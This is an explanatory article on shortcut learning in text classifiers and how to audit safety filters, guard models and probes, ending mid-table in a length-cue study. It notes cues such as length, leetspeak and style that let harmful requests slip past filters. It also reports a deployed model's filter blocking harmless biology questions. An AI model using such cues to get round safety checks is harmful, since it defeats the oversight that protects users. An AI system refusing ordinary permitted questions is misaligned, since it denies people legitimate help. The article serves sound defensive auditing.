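# Shortcut learning in text classifiers and how to detect it before deployment

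## What a shortcut is and why ordinary test accuracy misses it

A text classifier is a program that labels a piece of text, for example as spam or not spam, or as harmful or harmless. Developers usually train one on texts that people have labelled, using a learning algorithm that adjusts the classifier until its outputs match those labels. Social networks use text classifiers to moderate posts, and companies that offer AI models use them to catch requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. A classifier is called a filter when its label decides whether a system flags or blocks a message, prompt, response or conversation.

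Training pushes a classifier towards the right labels, regardless of how it arrives at them. If every harmful example in the data happens to be in capital letters and no harmless one is, a classifier that detects capitals will match the labels perfectly, and nothing in training will correct it. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The classifier passes its developer's tests but fails on ordinary users' text, where harmful requests also come in lower case.

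The intended feature is the property the classifier is supposed to detect, such as a request for harmful help. A cue is any property of the input that the classifier could use, such as a word, the length of the text, or the position of a passage. A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a label and a cue that has nothing to do with why a text deserves that label. The link holds in the dataset but may not hold in use. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a cue spuriously correlated with the label in the training data.

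Spurious correlations and shortcuts are easy to confuse, which causes trouble in an audit. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) separates them formally. An input's relevant features are those that solve the task in the intended way. A correlation between the label and any other feature is spurious, even if the two coincide in every example. It becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. Two classifiers trained on the same flawed dataset can therefore differ, since the data usually contains the intended feature too and one of them may have learned it. Finding a suspicious cue in the data gives an auditor a reason to test the model, but doesn't show that the model relies on the cue.

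On the same account, spurious correlations arise in two ways. Some exist in the world. Waterbirds appear against water more often than landbirds do, so a classifier of bird photographs can often be right by looking at the background. Others come from how the data was collected, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. A misuse filter can learn both kinds. People who want to make a nerve agent use more chemical vocabulary than the average user, and careful sampling won't remove that link. If the developer took all the harmful examples from a single forum, the forum's formatting will also predict the label, but better data collection would fix that.

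Whether a feature is relevant depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues give the example of sorting birds by habitat, where the background would be relevant and the bird would be the spurious feature.

### A filter that measures length

Suppose a team wants a filter for harmful requests. It collects 1,000 harmful texts from a list of one-line prompts, each at most 30 words long, and 1,000 harmless texts from a company's support emails, each at least 200 words long. The team shuffles the texts, trains a classifier on 1,600 of them and tests it on the other 400, 200 of each label. Testing on held-out texts is the ordinary way to check a classifier, because those texts weren't used to train it.

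If the classifier had learned to flag anything under 100 words, it would label all 400 held-out texts correctly. A classifier that had learned to recognise harmful requests would also score 100%, so the team couldn't tell from the score which one it had built.

The difference appears after release. The length rule lets through a harmful request in the middle of a 300-word letter, and the filter's accuracy on long harmful texts is 0%. The rule also flags short, harmless questions, such as what time it is in Lisbon.

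Real data are seldom that clean, but a few exceptions change less than one might hope. Let 2% of the texts on each side break the pattern:

| Group in the held-out sample | Texts | Length rule correct | Intended rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and short | 196 | 196 | 196 |
| Harmful and long | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Harmless and long | 196 | 196 | 196 |
| Harmless and short | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| All | 400 | 392 (98%) | 400 (100%) |

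Many teams would release a filter with 98% accuracy, and eight errors in 400 look like labeling mistakes. But if half of the harmful texts after release are long, this filter will miss half of all harmful texts.

The general reason is that the held-out sample comes from the same source as the training data and therefore repeats its correlations. Take any two decision rules $r_1$ and $r_2$. Their accuracies on a source can differ by no more than the probability that the rules disagree about a text from that source:

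$$|\text{acc}(r_1)-\text{acc}(r_2)| \le P(r_1(x)\neq r_2(x))$$

In the clean version of the example, the two rules never disagree on texts from the team's source, so the gap is zero. In the version with exceptions, they disagree on 2% of texts, and the gap is two points. A held-out sample of 40,000 texts would measure the same gap more precisely. The rules disagree on long harmful texts and short harmless ones, and the source contains hardly any of either.

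Held-out testing catches overfitting, because a classifier that has memorised its training examples does badly on fresh ones. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes overfitting from shortcuts, which work on fresh data from the same source but fail on data from a different one. The paper demonstrates this with a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network classified new pictures with the same arrangement very well, but fell to random guessing when location no longer indicated shape.

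At least three rules fit the original pictures: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. A test with shuffled sizes would rule out pixel counting but would not expose the rule the network had learned, which was location. A changed test set exposes a shortcut only if the change breaks the link between the label and the cue the model uses, so the test's designer has to suspect the right cue or vary many cues. The data also didn't indicate that shape was the intended rule, which is an expectation people bring to the pictures.

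### How the problem came to light in language

Much of the early evidence of shortcuts in text classifiers comes from natural language inference. The classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). To get training data, researchers showed paid online workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label.

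In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that the workers tended to write contradictions by adding a negation and neutral sentences by adding a purpose or a cause. Neutral hypotheses also tended to be longer than entailed ones. The researchers called these patterns annotation artifacts. A simple classifier that never saw the premise still labelled about 67% of one large dataset correctly. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 34%. Such a classifier is now known as a partial-input baseline. Judging whether one sentence follows from another requires reading both, so the classifier must have gained the extra 33 points or so from something other than inference.

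This established the correlation in the data. A year later, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test for three rules of thumb they suspected models were using. The broadest was to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. This rule correctly predicts that "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer", but it also wrongly predicts that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor". In MNLI, the dataset used to train the models, 2,158 examples supported the rule and 261 contradicted it, so a model that adopted it would usually be right on the examples where it applied.

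The HANS test set contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The rules of thumb give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. Four models, including BERT, then a leading language model, were tested on HANS after scoring well on the ordinary MNLI test. They were almost always right on the pairs where the rules worked. Where the rules failed, accuracy was under 10% in most cases, although guessing would have given 50%.

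A score that far below chance suggests that the models were applying a rule. If the odd, template-made sentences had only made them guess, they should have scored near 50%, but they gave the same wrong answer again and again. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, although other work had shown that it could handle grammar that depends on telling the two apart. McCoy and colleagues therefore attributed much of the failure to the training data, which did little to make the model use this ability. Adding HANS-like examples to the training set made the failures less severe. These scores are from 2019 models and don't show how current ones would perform, but the test's design can be used with any classifier.

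Geirhos and colleagues then grouped cases like these with others from medicine and image recognition under the name shortcut learning. One was a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had higher rates. Geirhos and colleagues advised against crediting a model with an ability when a shortcut would explain its score just as well.

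### Four kinds of filter

Developers use different methods to build filters that moderate content or catch misuse, and the method affects where a shortcut can come from and what an auditor can inspect.

A fine-tuned encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, with a small output layer that turns those numbers into a label. The developer starts with a network that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text, then trains it further on labelled examples. The BERT model in the HANS experiment was a fine-tuned encoder. Encoders need little computing power to run, and many accept only a limited amount of text at once. The developer usually still has the labelled examples, so an auditor can search them for suspicious cues.

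A guard model is a text-generating language model that a developer has trained further to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. It takes a message or conversation, often with a list of forbidden categories, and generates the label as text. The probability it assigns to the word "unsafe" can serve as a score. Guard models can generally take longer inputs than the older encoders, but they cost more to run.

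A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the language model it monitors, which are the numbers the model computes while it processes a text. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the text if the sum is high enough. The monitored model computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds little computation. Developers can also put a probe in front of a slower filter. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 checks every request and passes whatever it flags to a second model trained to judge inputs and outputs. The second model never checks a harmful request that the probe misses, so a shortcut in the probe can let through requests that the second model would have caught.

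A prompted language model is a general-purpose model that an operator instructs, in plain language, to judge whether a text breaks a written policy. The operator doesn't train it on labelled examples and can change the policy by editing the instructions. This makes the model harder to audit. It may well have picked up shortcuts during its general training, but there is no labelled dataset to search for them, so most of the evidence has to come from changing inputs and checking whether the verdicts change.

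### Error rates and the threshold

Most filters score each text and flag it when the score reaches a set threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the filter flags. The false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that it misses, and recall on harmful inputs is one minus that rate. Accuracy combines the two error rates, weighted by how common harmful inputs are in the test, so it can be nearly useless when harmful inputs are rare. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a filter that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

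Lowering the threshold makes the filter flag more, so false negatives fall or stay the same and false positives rise or stay the same. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one such deliberate choice for Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. Anthropic set the cybersecurity filters to react to requests it knew were probably benign, as a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones would get past.

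Changing the threshold can't fix a shortcut, though, because it doesn't change the order of the scores. Suppose the length filter always gives longer texts lower scores. To catch the harmful request inside the 300-word letter, the developer has to lower the threshold until the filter flags every text of 300 words or fewer, whatever it is about.

### What an outsider could learn from "What is protein?"

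The day after Fable 5 was released, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" The system flagged the question and switched the writer to a less capable model. By the time the newsletter published *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, the same question got a normal answer.

The question is harmless by any ordinary standard, so this was a false positive. The filter may have learned a shortcut, reacting to biological words because they were common in the harmful training examples and rare in the harmless ones. A very low threshold would produce the same result, and so would a policy that puts nearly all biology off limits. The later normal answer doesn't help to choose between these explanations, since Anthropic might have changed the filter, the threshold or the policy in the meantime.

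A larger test can measure how often a filter wrongly blocks harmless questions. In seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous tester gave Fable 5 120 harmless multiple-choice questions, 15 from each of eight academic subjects. The safety filter blocked 43 of them. It blocked 11 of the 15 virology questions and all 15 in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered all 120.

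The results show that the filter was oversensitive in biology, chemistry and medicine, not in every subject. The tester also took them as a sign that the filter couldn't tell a mention of biology from research biology, but the evidence for this is weaker. High-school biology and virology differ by only four unblocked questions, all in virology. If both subjects had the same underlying block rate, all four would fall in virology by chance about one time in twenty. The line between blocked and allowed questions was also inconsistent. The Polish site Spider's Web, in *Najpotężniejsze AI na świecie nie chce mówić o katarze* (2026), reported tests by The Verge in which Fable 5 declined questions about mitochondria and cell membranes but answered some about DNA and cancer. Reliance on particular words could produce a pattern like this, but so could a broad policy with imprecise boundaries.

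Anthropic gave its own explanation in August, in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It said it had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. It then rewrote the rules that define what the filter should catch, made new training data from them and retrained the filter. In Anthropic's own tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%. If that account is right, biology itself was close to being the intended feature in June, much as the background becomes relevant when the task is to sort birds by habitat, and a filter that reacted to a question about protein was working roughly as Anthropic intended.

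Even so, the explanation covers only what Anthropic meant the filter to do. Users' screenshots can't establish whether the filter had learned the topic of biology or a set of words that usually go with it. An outsider can reword a question and see whether the block disappears, but can't see the score, the threshold, the training data or the written rules, and the company can change the system overnight. Misses are even harder to observe from outside, because a user with a blocked homework question complains in public, while somebody whose harmful request went through has no reason to. Outsiders therefore can't tell from an 85% drop in fallbacks how many harmful requests now pass. Anthropic says it verified that the retrained filter still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but its announcement doesn't include a false negative rate.

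## Which cues to suspect first: why a classifier prefers one cue to another

An auditor can usually list dozens of cues that might separate harmful from harmless texts in a training set, but has time to test only some of them. When a cue and the intended feature predict the label equally well, a classifier could learn either. Experiments since 2020 have shown that which one it learns is fairly predictable, so the auditor can first test the cues the classifier is most likely to learn.

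### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the labels in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. Capital letters, for example, are more available than a request for harmful help, because a text classifier can detect them from the characters alone but has to work out what the whole message means to recognise the request.

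The researchers generated artificial examples from two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut, so they could vary how predictive and how available each feature was independently. The core number indicated the right label 90% of the time. They mixed both numbers into a list of 100 and made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a larger factor than the core number. They compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data, which also makes some use of the shortcut. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature. Deeper networks had a stronger bias toward the more available feature.

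For a wide network with two layers, and under several simplifying approximations, the paper also derives which feature has more influence. Write $a$ for the scale of a feature's signal and $\mu$ for a number that rises with its predictivity. The network is more sensitive to feature 1 when

$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2$$

A feature that is right 90% of the time has $\mu \approx 1.28$, and one that is right 85% of the time has $\mu \approx 1.04$. By this formula, the classifier favors the less accurate feature once that feature's signal is about 24% larger. The formula gives only the direction of the bias, and the experiments used much larger ratios, up to 64 in the tests of depth. They also used only number lists and images, so the evidence for text must come from elsewhere.

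### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules rather than complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an extreme form of it. On synthetic datasets, networks relied only on the simplest feature, even when every complex feature predicted the label better. They also stayed highly confident when several complex features contradicted the simple one. A classifier's confident score is therefore weak evidence that it has detected the intended feature.

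*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains the bias by treating learning as compression. One can record a dataset's labels compactly by writing down a rule and then corrections for the texts it gets wrong. A simple rule is short but may need many corrections. A more complex rule shortens the whole record only if it avoids enough corrections to make up for its extra length.

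Suppose a cue matches the label in 98% of the training texts, and the intended rule makes no errors but takes 1,000 more bits to describe. An efficient code needs about 0.14 bits per text to correct the cue's errors, so the intended rule starts to give the shorter total description at about 7,100 texts, of which about 140 contradict the cue. If no text contradicts the cue, the intended rule never gives the shorter description, however much data the developer adds. The 1,000 bits are invented, and the actual number is hard to measure for a real filter. On a partly synthetic benchmark, though, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved from simple to complex features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

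### A model can represent a feature without using it

Pretraining, the general language learning that comes before fine-tuning, affects which features are available. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on a finding by Lovering and colleagues that one can predict a feature's influence on a fine-tuned model from how easily the feature can be extracted after pretraining and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contain.

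In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested how pretraining affects which cues a model prefers. They built 20 classification tasks, each pairing one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features. In one task, every positive training sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also had "the" before "a". The two features conflicted in the test sentences, so the model's answers showed which rule it had learned. They fine-tuned 13 versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, each pretrained on between 1 million and about 30 billion words.

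Separate control tests showed that most of the models could represent the grammatical features, including models with little pretraining. Most of them still used the surface feature when the training data allowed either. Only the version pretrained on 30 billion words chose the grammatical rule with any consistency, and it still often chose the surface rule. So even if an auditor shows that a filter can recognise harmful intent, the filter may base its decisions on something else.

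Among the surface features, the models readily used capitalisation and, to a lesser extent, particular words and word order, but made little use of sentence length.

### Measuring feature strength

A feature-strength study from August 2026 ran this kind of contest on a much larger scale. In its running example, each text is in Spanish or English and is either code or prose, and the classifier trains on only two of the four combinations.

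| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Training, class X | Held out |
| English | Held out | Training, class Y |

If one class contains English prose and the other contains Spanish code, a classifier can fit the training texts perfectly by learning to distinguish either English from Spanish or prose from code. Testing the classifier on Spanish prose and English code reveals which cue it learned. A fine-tuned language model sorted these test texts by language.

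The study covered 37 features. Some were mechanical, such as all capitals, a planted emoji or "leetspeak", in which digits replace letters. Others concerned style, such as hedging or a formal tone. A few concerned the content that safety filters look for, including harmful advice, lying and sycophancy, which here meant going along with a user's false claim. Of the 666 possible pairs of features, 663 could fill all four cells of a grid. The study tested each of these pairs twice, the second time with the correlation reversed (English code against Spanish prose), for a total of 1,326 contests.

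Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each had the required features. Both classes drew on the same pool of topics. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. In one version, the author fine-tuned the whole model to answer X or Y. In another, a mean-pooled probe used the model's activations averaged over the whole passage. A further probe used only the activations at the point where the model was about to answer.

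The study measured each outcome in log-odds. If a classifier gives class X a probability $p$, the log-odds are $\ell=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Zero means the two classes are equally likely, 2.2 means 90% for X, and 5 means more than 99%. In the example, the score difference between language and code is

$$D=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ell(\text{Spanish prose})-\ell(\text{English code})\right]$$

where each $\ell$ is an average over the texts in that cell. $D$ is positive if the classifier follows language and negative if it follows code.

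The study then gave each feature $A$ a single number, its strength $s_A$, chosen so that the differences in strength matched the measured scores as closely as possible:

$$D_{AB}\approx s_A-s_B$$

Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way. Each player has one rating, and the difference between two players' ratings is used to predict the result. To test this idea, the author left out one pair at a time, recalculated the strengths from the remaining pairs and predicted the missing result. The predicted winner was correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuned classifiers and 96.5% with probes, compared with about half for guessing.

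Leetspeak and language were among the strongest features, while lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. A safety filter is therefore likely to rely on almost any cue that coincides with the intended feature, rather than on the feature itself. In Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, harmfulness became more competitive under fine-tuning, but lying and sycophancy gained less.

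The rankings also depended on the kind of classifier. Probe rankings were nearly identical across five language models, but they agreed only moderately with the rankings for fine-tuned classifiers, with a rank correlation of 0.63. Fine-tuned classifiers were much more sensitive to small planted marks than the averaged activations would suggest. A cue that had no effect on a probe may therefore still affect a guard model trained on the same data.

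### Why an averaging probe follows the largest signal

The result for the mean-pooled probe follows from a short calculation. Suppose each feature shifts the average activation of a passage by a fixed amount. Let $a$ be $+1$ for Spanish and $-1$ for English, and let $b$ be $+1$ for code and $-1$ for prose. The average activation is then roughly

$$h=m+a\,u+b\,v$$

where $m$ is a baseline, $u$ is the shift due to language and $v$ is the shift due to code. The training classes are Spanish code, centred on $m+u+v$, and English prose, centred on $m-u-v$. A simple probe compares texts along the line between the two centres, which has the direction $u+v$. Its score for Spanish prose, measured from the midpoint, is

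$$(u-v)\cdot(u+v)=\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert v\rVert^2$$

If language shifts the activations more than code does, Spanish prose gets a positive score, and the probe puts it in the Spanish class. English code gets the same score with the opposite sign, so the probe classifies it by language too. The squared size of each feature's shift acts as that feature's strength.

This is exact for a probe that assigns each text to the nearest class centre, and approximate for the probes in the study, which were trained with a strong penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because a probe needs larger weights to use a feature with a small signal. Hermann and colleagues found little or no bias in linear models, but that doesn't rule out bias in a linear probe trained with such a penalty. The probe's inputs are also activations from a deep, nonlinear network, which may already have made some features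 much larger than others.

### Steering the classifier towards the intended feature

The feature-strength study tried several remedies, including naming the intended feature in the prompt. For example, one prompt told the model to classify texts by how many specific figures they contained and to ignore everything else. This shifted fine-tuned classifiers towards the named feature in a large majority of cases, and in the 27-billion-parameter model it worked even when the named feature was lying. It had little effect on probes, because the instruction changed the model's answer but barely changed its activations for the passage, which were the averaging probe's only input.

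Developers of guard models can use this result, since a guard model often receives a written policy along with the text. Instructions can also help a language model that learns a task from examples in its prompt. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) reports that they worked particularly well in models already trained to follow instructions. Naming the intended cue doesn't guarantee that the model will use it, so an auditor still needs to test the finished filter.

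Counterexamples are a more direct remedy. In these training texts, the cue and the intended feature disagree, and the label follows the intended feature. In the feature-strength study, the number of counterexamples mattered, but their share of the dataset did not. The compression argument supports this finding, because each exception to a rule lengthens the description of the data, and adding texts that fit the rule changes that extra length only slowly. A developer who halves the share of counterexamples by doubling the dataset with texts from the same flawed source needn't assume that their effect has vanished.

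Warstadt and colleagues found that a few counterexamples can be enough when a model already tends to prefer the intended cue. In one task, their most heavily pretrained model switched to the grammatical rule after 10 counterexamples in 10,000 sentences (0.1%). Models pretrained on 10 or 100 million words generally needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million words never switched completely. The sentences were short and artificial, and the features were simple, so 10 shouldn't be used as a target for a misuse filter.

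Adding a third cell of the grid is a stronger version of the same remedy. In the running example, the developer who wants to detect code adds English code to the training set, labelled as code, and keeps Spanish prose for testing. This shifted the score towards the intended feature by 10 to 20 units of log-odds for nearly every pair, and the classifier labelled the fourth cell correctly in 69% of cases. It failed consistently when the shortcut was stronger than the intended feature by more than about 12.7 units. Most of those failures involved safety behaviours such as lying, and the third cell had almost no effect against leetspeak. If a team finds slang throughout its harmful examples, adding harmless slang may not solve the problem, so the team also needs to test harmful requests in plain English.

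### How far to trust the strength ranking

A human designed the study's experiments and wrote up the results, but an automated research system did much of the work in between, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author gave the overall story around an 80% chance of being right, thought at least one conclusion was probably wrong, and worried most about how the passages were generated. The broad ordering agrees with earlier work on simplicity and availability, so it is a reasonable basis for deciding what to test first, but not for skipping tests.

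Training was also unstable when two features had similar strengths. About 40% of fine-tuning runs in these cases produced a classifier that gave nearly every text the same label, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the classifier learned. Reversing the correlation between the features could also change which one it learned. A model trained to distinguish confident, happy texts from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but a model trained with the moods swapped learned confidence. An audit result therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested, so a retrained filter needs testing again.

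Text length was not among the 37 features, so the study doesn't show whether a classifier would prefer length to harmfulness. The training passages also weren't matched for length, although in a check, length predicted the winner of a contest only 53% of the time.

### Shortcuts in words, style and subject matter

*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark, sorts shortcuts into three groups that auditors can use to organise their suspicions. Occurrence shortcuts rely on a particular term, its synonyms or words from one category, such as city names. Style shortcuts rely on how formal a text is or whose writing it resembles. Concept shortcuts rely on subjects in the text other than the one being classified, as when a classifier predicts a reviewer's rating of a beer's texture from comments on its smell.

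The team planted these cues in reviews and short emotional texts. In one dataset of Yelp reviews, they added the word "honestly" to every five-star review, half of the three-star reviews and none of the one-star reviews. They then tested models on texts with the normal pattern and with the pattern reversed. With "honestly" as the cue in the emotion dataset, BERT's accuracy fell from 91% on the normal texts to 20% on the reversed ones.

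Cues in sentence structure are harder to find than planted words. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models learned to associate subject areas with syntactic templates, which are common sequences of parts of speech. If a developer generates all the harmful prompts from a few templates and collects the harmless ones from users, a filter trained on them could learn the templates even after the developer removes every suspicious word.

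### Does a larger or different model remove the problem?

There is some support for the idea that scale helps. More pretraining reduced RoBERTa's use of surface features, and harmfulness was a stronger cue in the larger Qwen model. Zhou and colleagues tested this idea by fine-tuning three of Meta's Llama models on the same planted shortcuts as BERT. The table shows how far macro F1 fell when the pattern reversed. Macro F1 is a score out of 100 that accounts for both misses and false alarms in each class. Every fall shown is statistically significant.

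| Planted cue and dataset | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal or casual style, Yelp | 21.5 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 25.1 |
| Shakespeare's or Hemingway's style, Yelp | 33.4 | 5.4 | 13.4 | 8.4 |
| City or country names, emotions | 42.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Formal or casual style, emotions | 49.1 | 35.9 | 36.7 | 31.5 |
| Shakespeare's or Hemingway's style, emotions | 45.1 | 31.3 | 34.0 | 36.7 |

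The Llama models nearly stopped using city and country names but still depended heavily on style in the emotion dataset. The 13-billion-parameter model did worse than the 7-billion-parameter version on both Yelp style cues, and the newer Llama 3 did worse than BERT on one of them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that better models may also be better at detecting subtle cues. Scale makes the intended feature more available, but it can also make the shortcut more available. Zhou and colleagues also tried three training methods designed to resist shortcuts, and none was robust to every type of shortcut.

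Switching encoders helps with some cues but not others. *UNMASK* (2026) examined suspicious features in MNLI, the inference dataset behind the HANS experiment, by removing each one and measuring the change in the model's output. BERT and RoBERTa both used six of these features, and BERT alone used another three. Word overlap between the two sentences, the same kind of cue that McCoy and colleagues exposed in 2019, had the largest effect. Removing it lowered the probability of "entailment" by about 15 percentage points on average.

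A more radical change is to replace a discriminative classifier with a generative one. A discriminative classifier estimates the probability of each label given the text. A generative classifier estimates how likely the text would be under each label and picks the label that makes it most likely. In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, a workshop paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) found that the generative classifiers they tested relied on shortcuts. Some researchers had argued, mostly from work on images, that generative classifiers avoid them.

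Their best-controlled experiment compared a small generative network with a discriminative one of almost equal size, using artificial data in which a cue matched the label 90% of the time. The generative network did worse, especially on examples where the cue was misleading. A generative classifier has to model everything that usually accompanies a label, including the cue, whereas a discriminative one can ignore features it doesn't need to predict the label.

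They also compared BERT with GPT-2, an older text-generating model, on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. In this dataset, words for religious, racial and other identities correlate with toxicity. The relevant measure is worst-group accuracy, the classifier's accuracy on the combination of label and cue it handles worst.

| Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments | 3.3M parameters | 30.3M | 120.4M | Pretrained |
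|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | 38.1% | 43.3% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-2, scoring the text under each label | 0.0% | 27.1% | 36.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-2, reading the text and then predicting the label | 3.8% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 40.6% |

Overall accuracy stayed between 88% and 93%, even though worst-group accuracy varied widely. Making BERT about 36 times larger raised its worst-group accuracy by only four points. The 0.0% may only mean that the model labelled every comment as non-toxic. A small model of a different design also scored zero on its worst group and had exactly the same overall accuracy, 88.6%, as we would expect if both models had done this.

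The method in the last row, which is the closest to a guard model's, did best at two sizes, but the pretrained version fell behind BERT. Kasa and colleagues trained these models with one random seed, so small gaps may not reappear after retraining. BERT and GPT-2 also differ in more than their method of classification. The results support comparing candidate filters by worst-group accuracy on the cues that matter for the product, rather than choosing a model family in the hope that it will be immune to shortcuts.

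### An order for checking cues

A strong cue does no damage if it is equally common under both labels, so the auditor should begin with cues that differ between the harmful and harmless training texts. Among those, the evidence suggests roughly this order:

1. **Properties of the whole text:** language, unusual spelling, capitalisation and encoding. Language and leetspeak were among the strongest features in the 2026 study, and adding a third training cell barely weakened leetspeak.
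2. **Marks left by the data source:** fixed openings, signatures, emoji, random strings and leftover formatting. These deserve particular attention in guard models and other fine-tuned classifiers, which can react to a mark that appears only once.
3. **Individual words and vocabulary:** technical terms, negations, slang and the names of groups of people. A biology filter needs harmless biology in its test set, and a toxicity filter needs harmless comments that mention religion or race.
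4. **Style and sentence structure:** formal or casual wording, imitation of a particular author, and repeated templates. Synthetic data needs this check most, because one model or template may have produced all the texts under one label.
5. **Accompanying subjects and attitudes:** a topic, tone or opinion that tends to appear beside the intended feature. A fraud filter might learn urgency, for example, and miss a patient, polite scam.

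Length and position belong on the list regardless of the other results, because they are easy to measure and the strength ranking does not include length.

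## Length and position as cues

Developers can't delete length and position from the training data as they could a telltale signature, because every text has a length and every passage has a position in its text. They can only keep these cues from differing between harmful and harmless examples. Such differences are common because of ordinary decisions about how to collect and prepare the data.

### How the cues get into a dataset

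A length cue arises most easily when the two classes come from different sources, as happened with the length filter described earlier. People who write harmful prompts for a dataset have little reason to add three pages of context, whereas real users paste in contracts, code and old drafts.

*When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) describes an Urdu news dataset whose fake articles average 117 words and whose real ones average 35. A classifier trained on it labelled 99.7% of a second dataset as fake, although half of its articles were real. Both classes in the second dataset average 160 to 170 words, so Haroon concludes that the classifier had learned to call long articles fake. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't isolate length. Half of the articles in the first dataset have at most 39 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a few very long fakes probably explain much of the gap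 between the averages. Cutting every article to 50 words lowered the score on the first dataset by only 0.007. The reported macro F1 of 0.005 on the second dataset is probably the score for the real class alone, because a classifier that calls nearly everything fake would get a macro F1 of about 0.33 there.

Synthetic conversations can create a position cue. *CompanionSafe* (2026) describes the training data for a guard model that monitors AI companions. The researchers took conversations that had gone wrong and discarded everything after the first harmful reply in each. What remained became the unsafe example, and the same conversation up to the previous reply became the safe one. This keeps topic and style nearly constant within a pair, but the harmful reply always comes last in the unsafe example. The number of replies can also reveal the label. If the first harmful reply never comes later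 than reply 20, the safe examples all end by reply 19, so any example in these pairs with 20 replies is unsafe.

*UniGuard* (2026) generated conversations with a prompt that asked for a label "straightforward from the final assistant response" and also for one that depended on the whole conversation. A language model can satisfy both requests by always writing a slow build-up to a harmful last reply. This guard model has to judge the latest reply, so its developers partly want it to attend to the end, but the same data would be a poor basis for a filter that reads whole conversations.

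Truncation affects both cues. Many encoders accept a fixed number of tokens and drop the rest, usually from the end, so all texts above the limit have the same length when they reach the classifier. If the harmful part of a long training text comes after the cut, the classifier receives a harmless opening with a harmful label. It can fit that label only by using what remains, such as the topic or the fact that the text fills the available space, and it gets no training in detecting harm late in a text. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) lists truncation among the suspected causes of models' bias toward the beginnings of texts.

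### What a classifier does when length predicts the label

Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2023) tested length as a cue in *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*. They had encountered this cue in insurance, where the files of catastrophic claims differ in length from those of basic claims. Their experiment used four public datasets: Amazon and Yelp reviews, each labelled positive or negative; MNLI, an inference dataset; and QNLI, in which the classifier decides whether a passage answers a question.

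Discarding selected texts made length predict the label in four datasets. The filtered Yelp data contained only negative reviews longer than 127 tokens and positive reviews shorter than that. The Amazon threshold was 92 tokens. In QNLI, one class had texts of up to 48 tokens and the other had longer ones, and in MNLI each of the three labels had its own length range. RoBERTa was then fine-tuned on the filtered data.

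Each test set was split by the same rule used in training. Gap-test contained the texts that followed the rule, such as long negative reviews, and Reverse-test contained those that broke it, such as short negative reviews.

| Dataset | Same pattern | Reversed pattern | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 100.0% | 0.0% | 53.4% |
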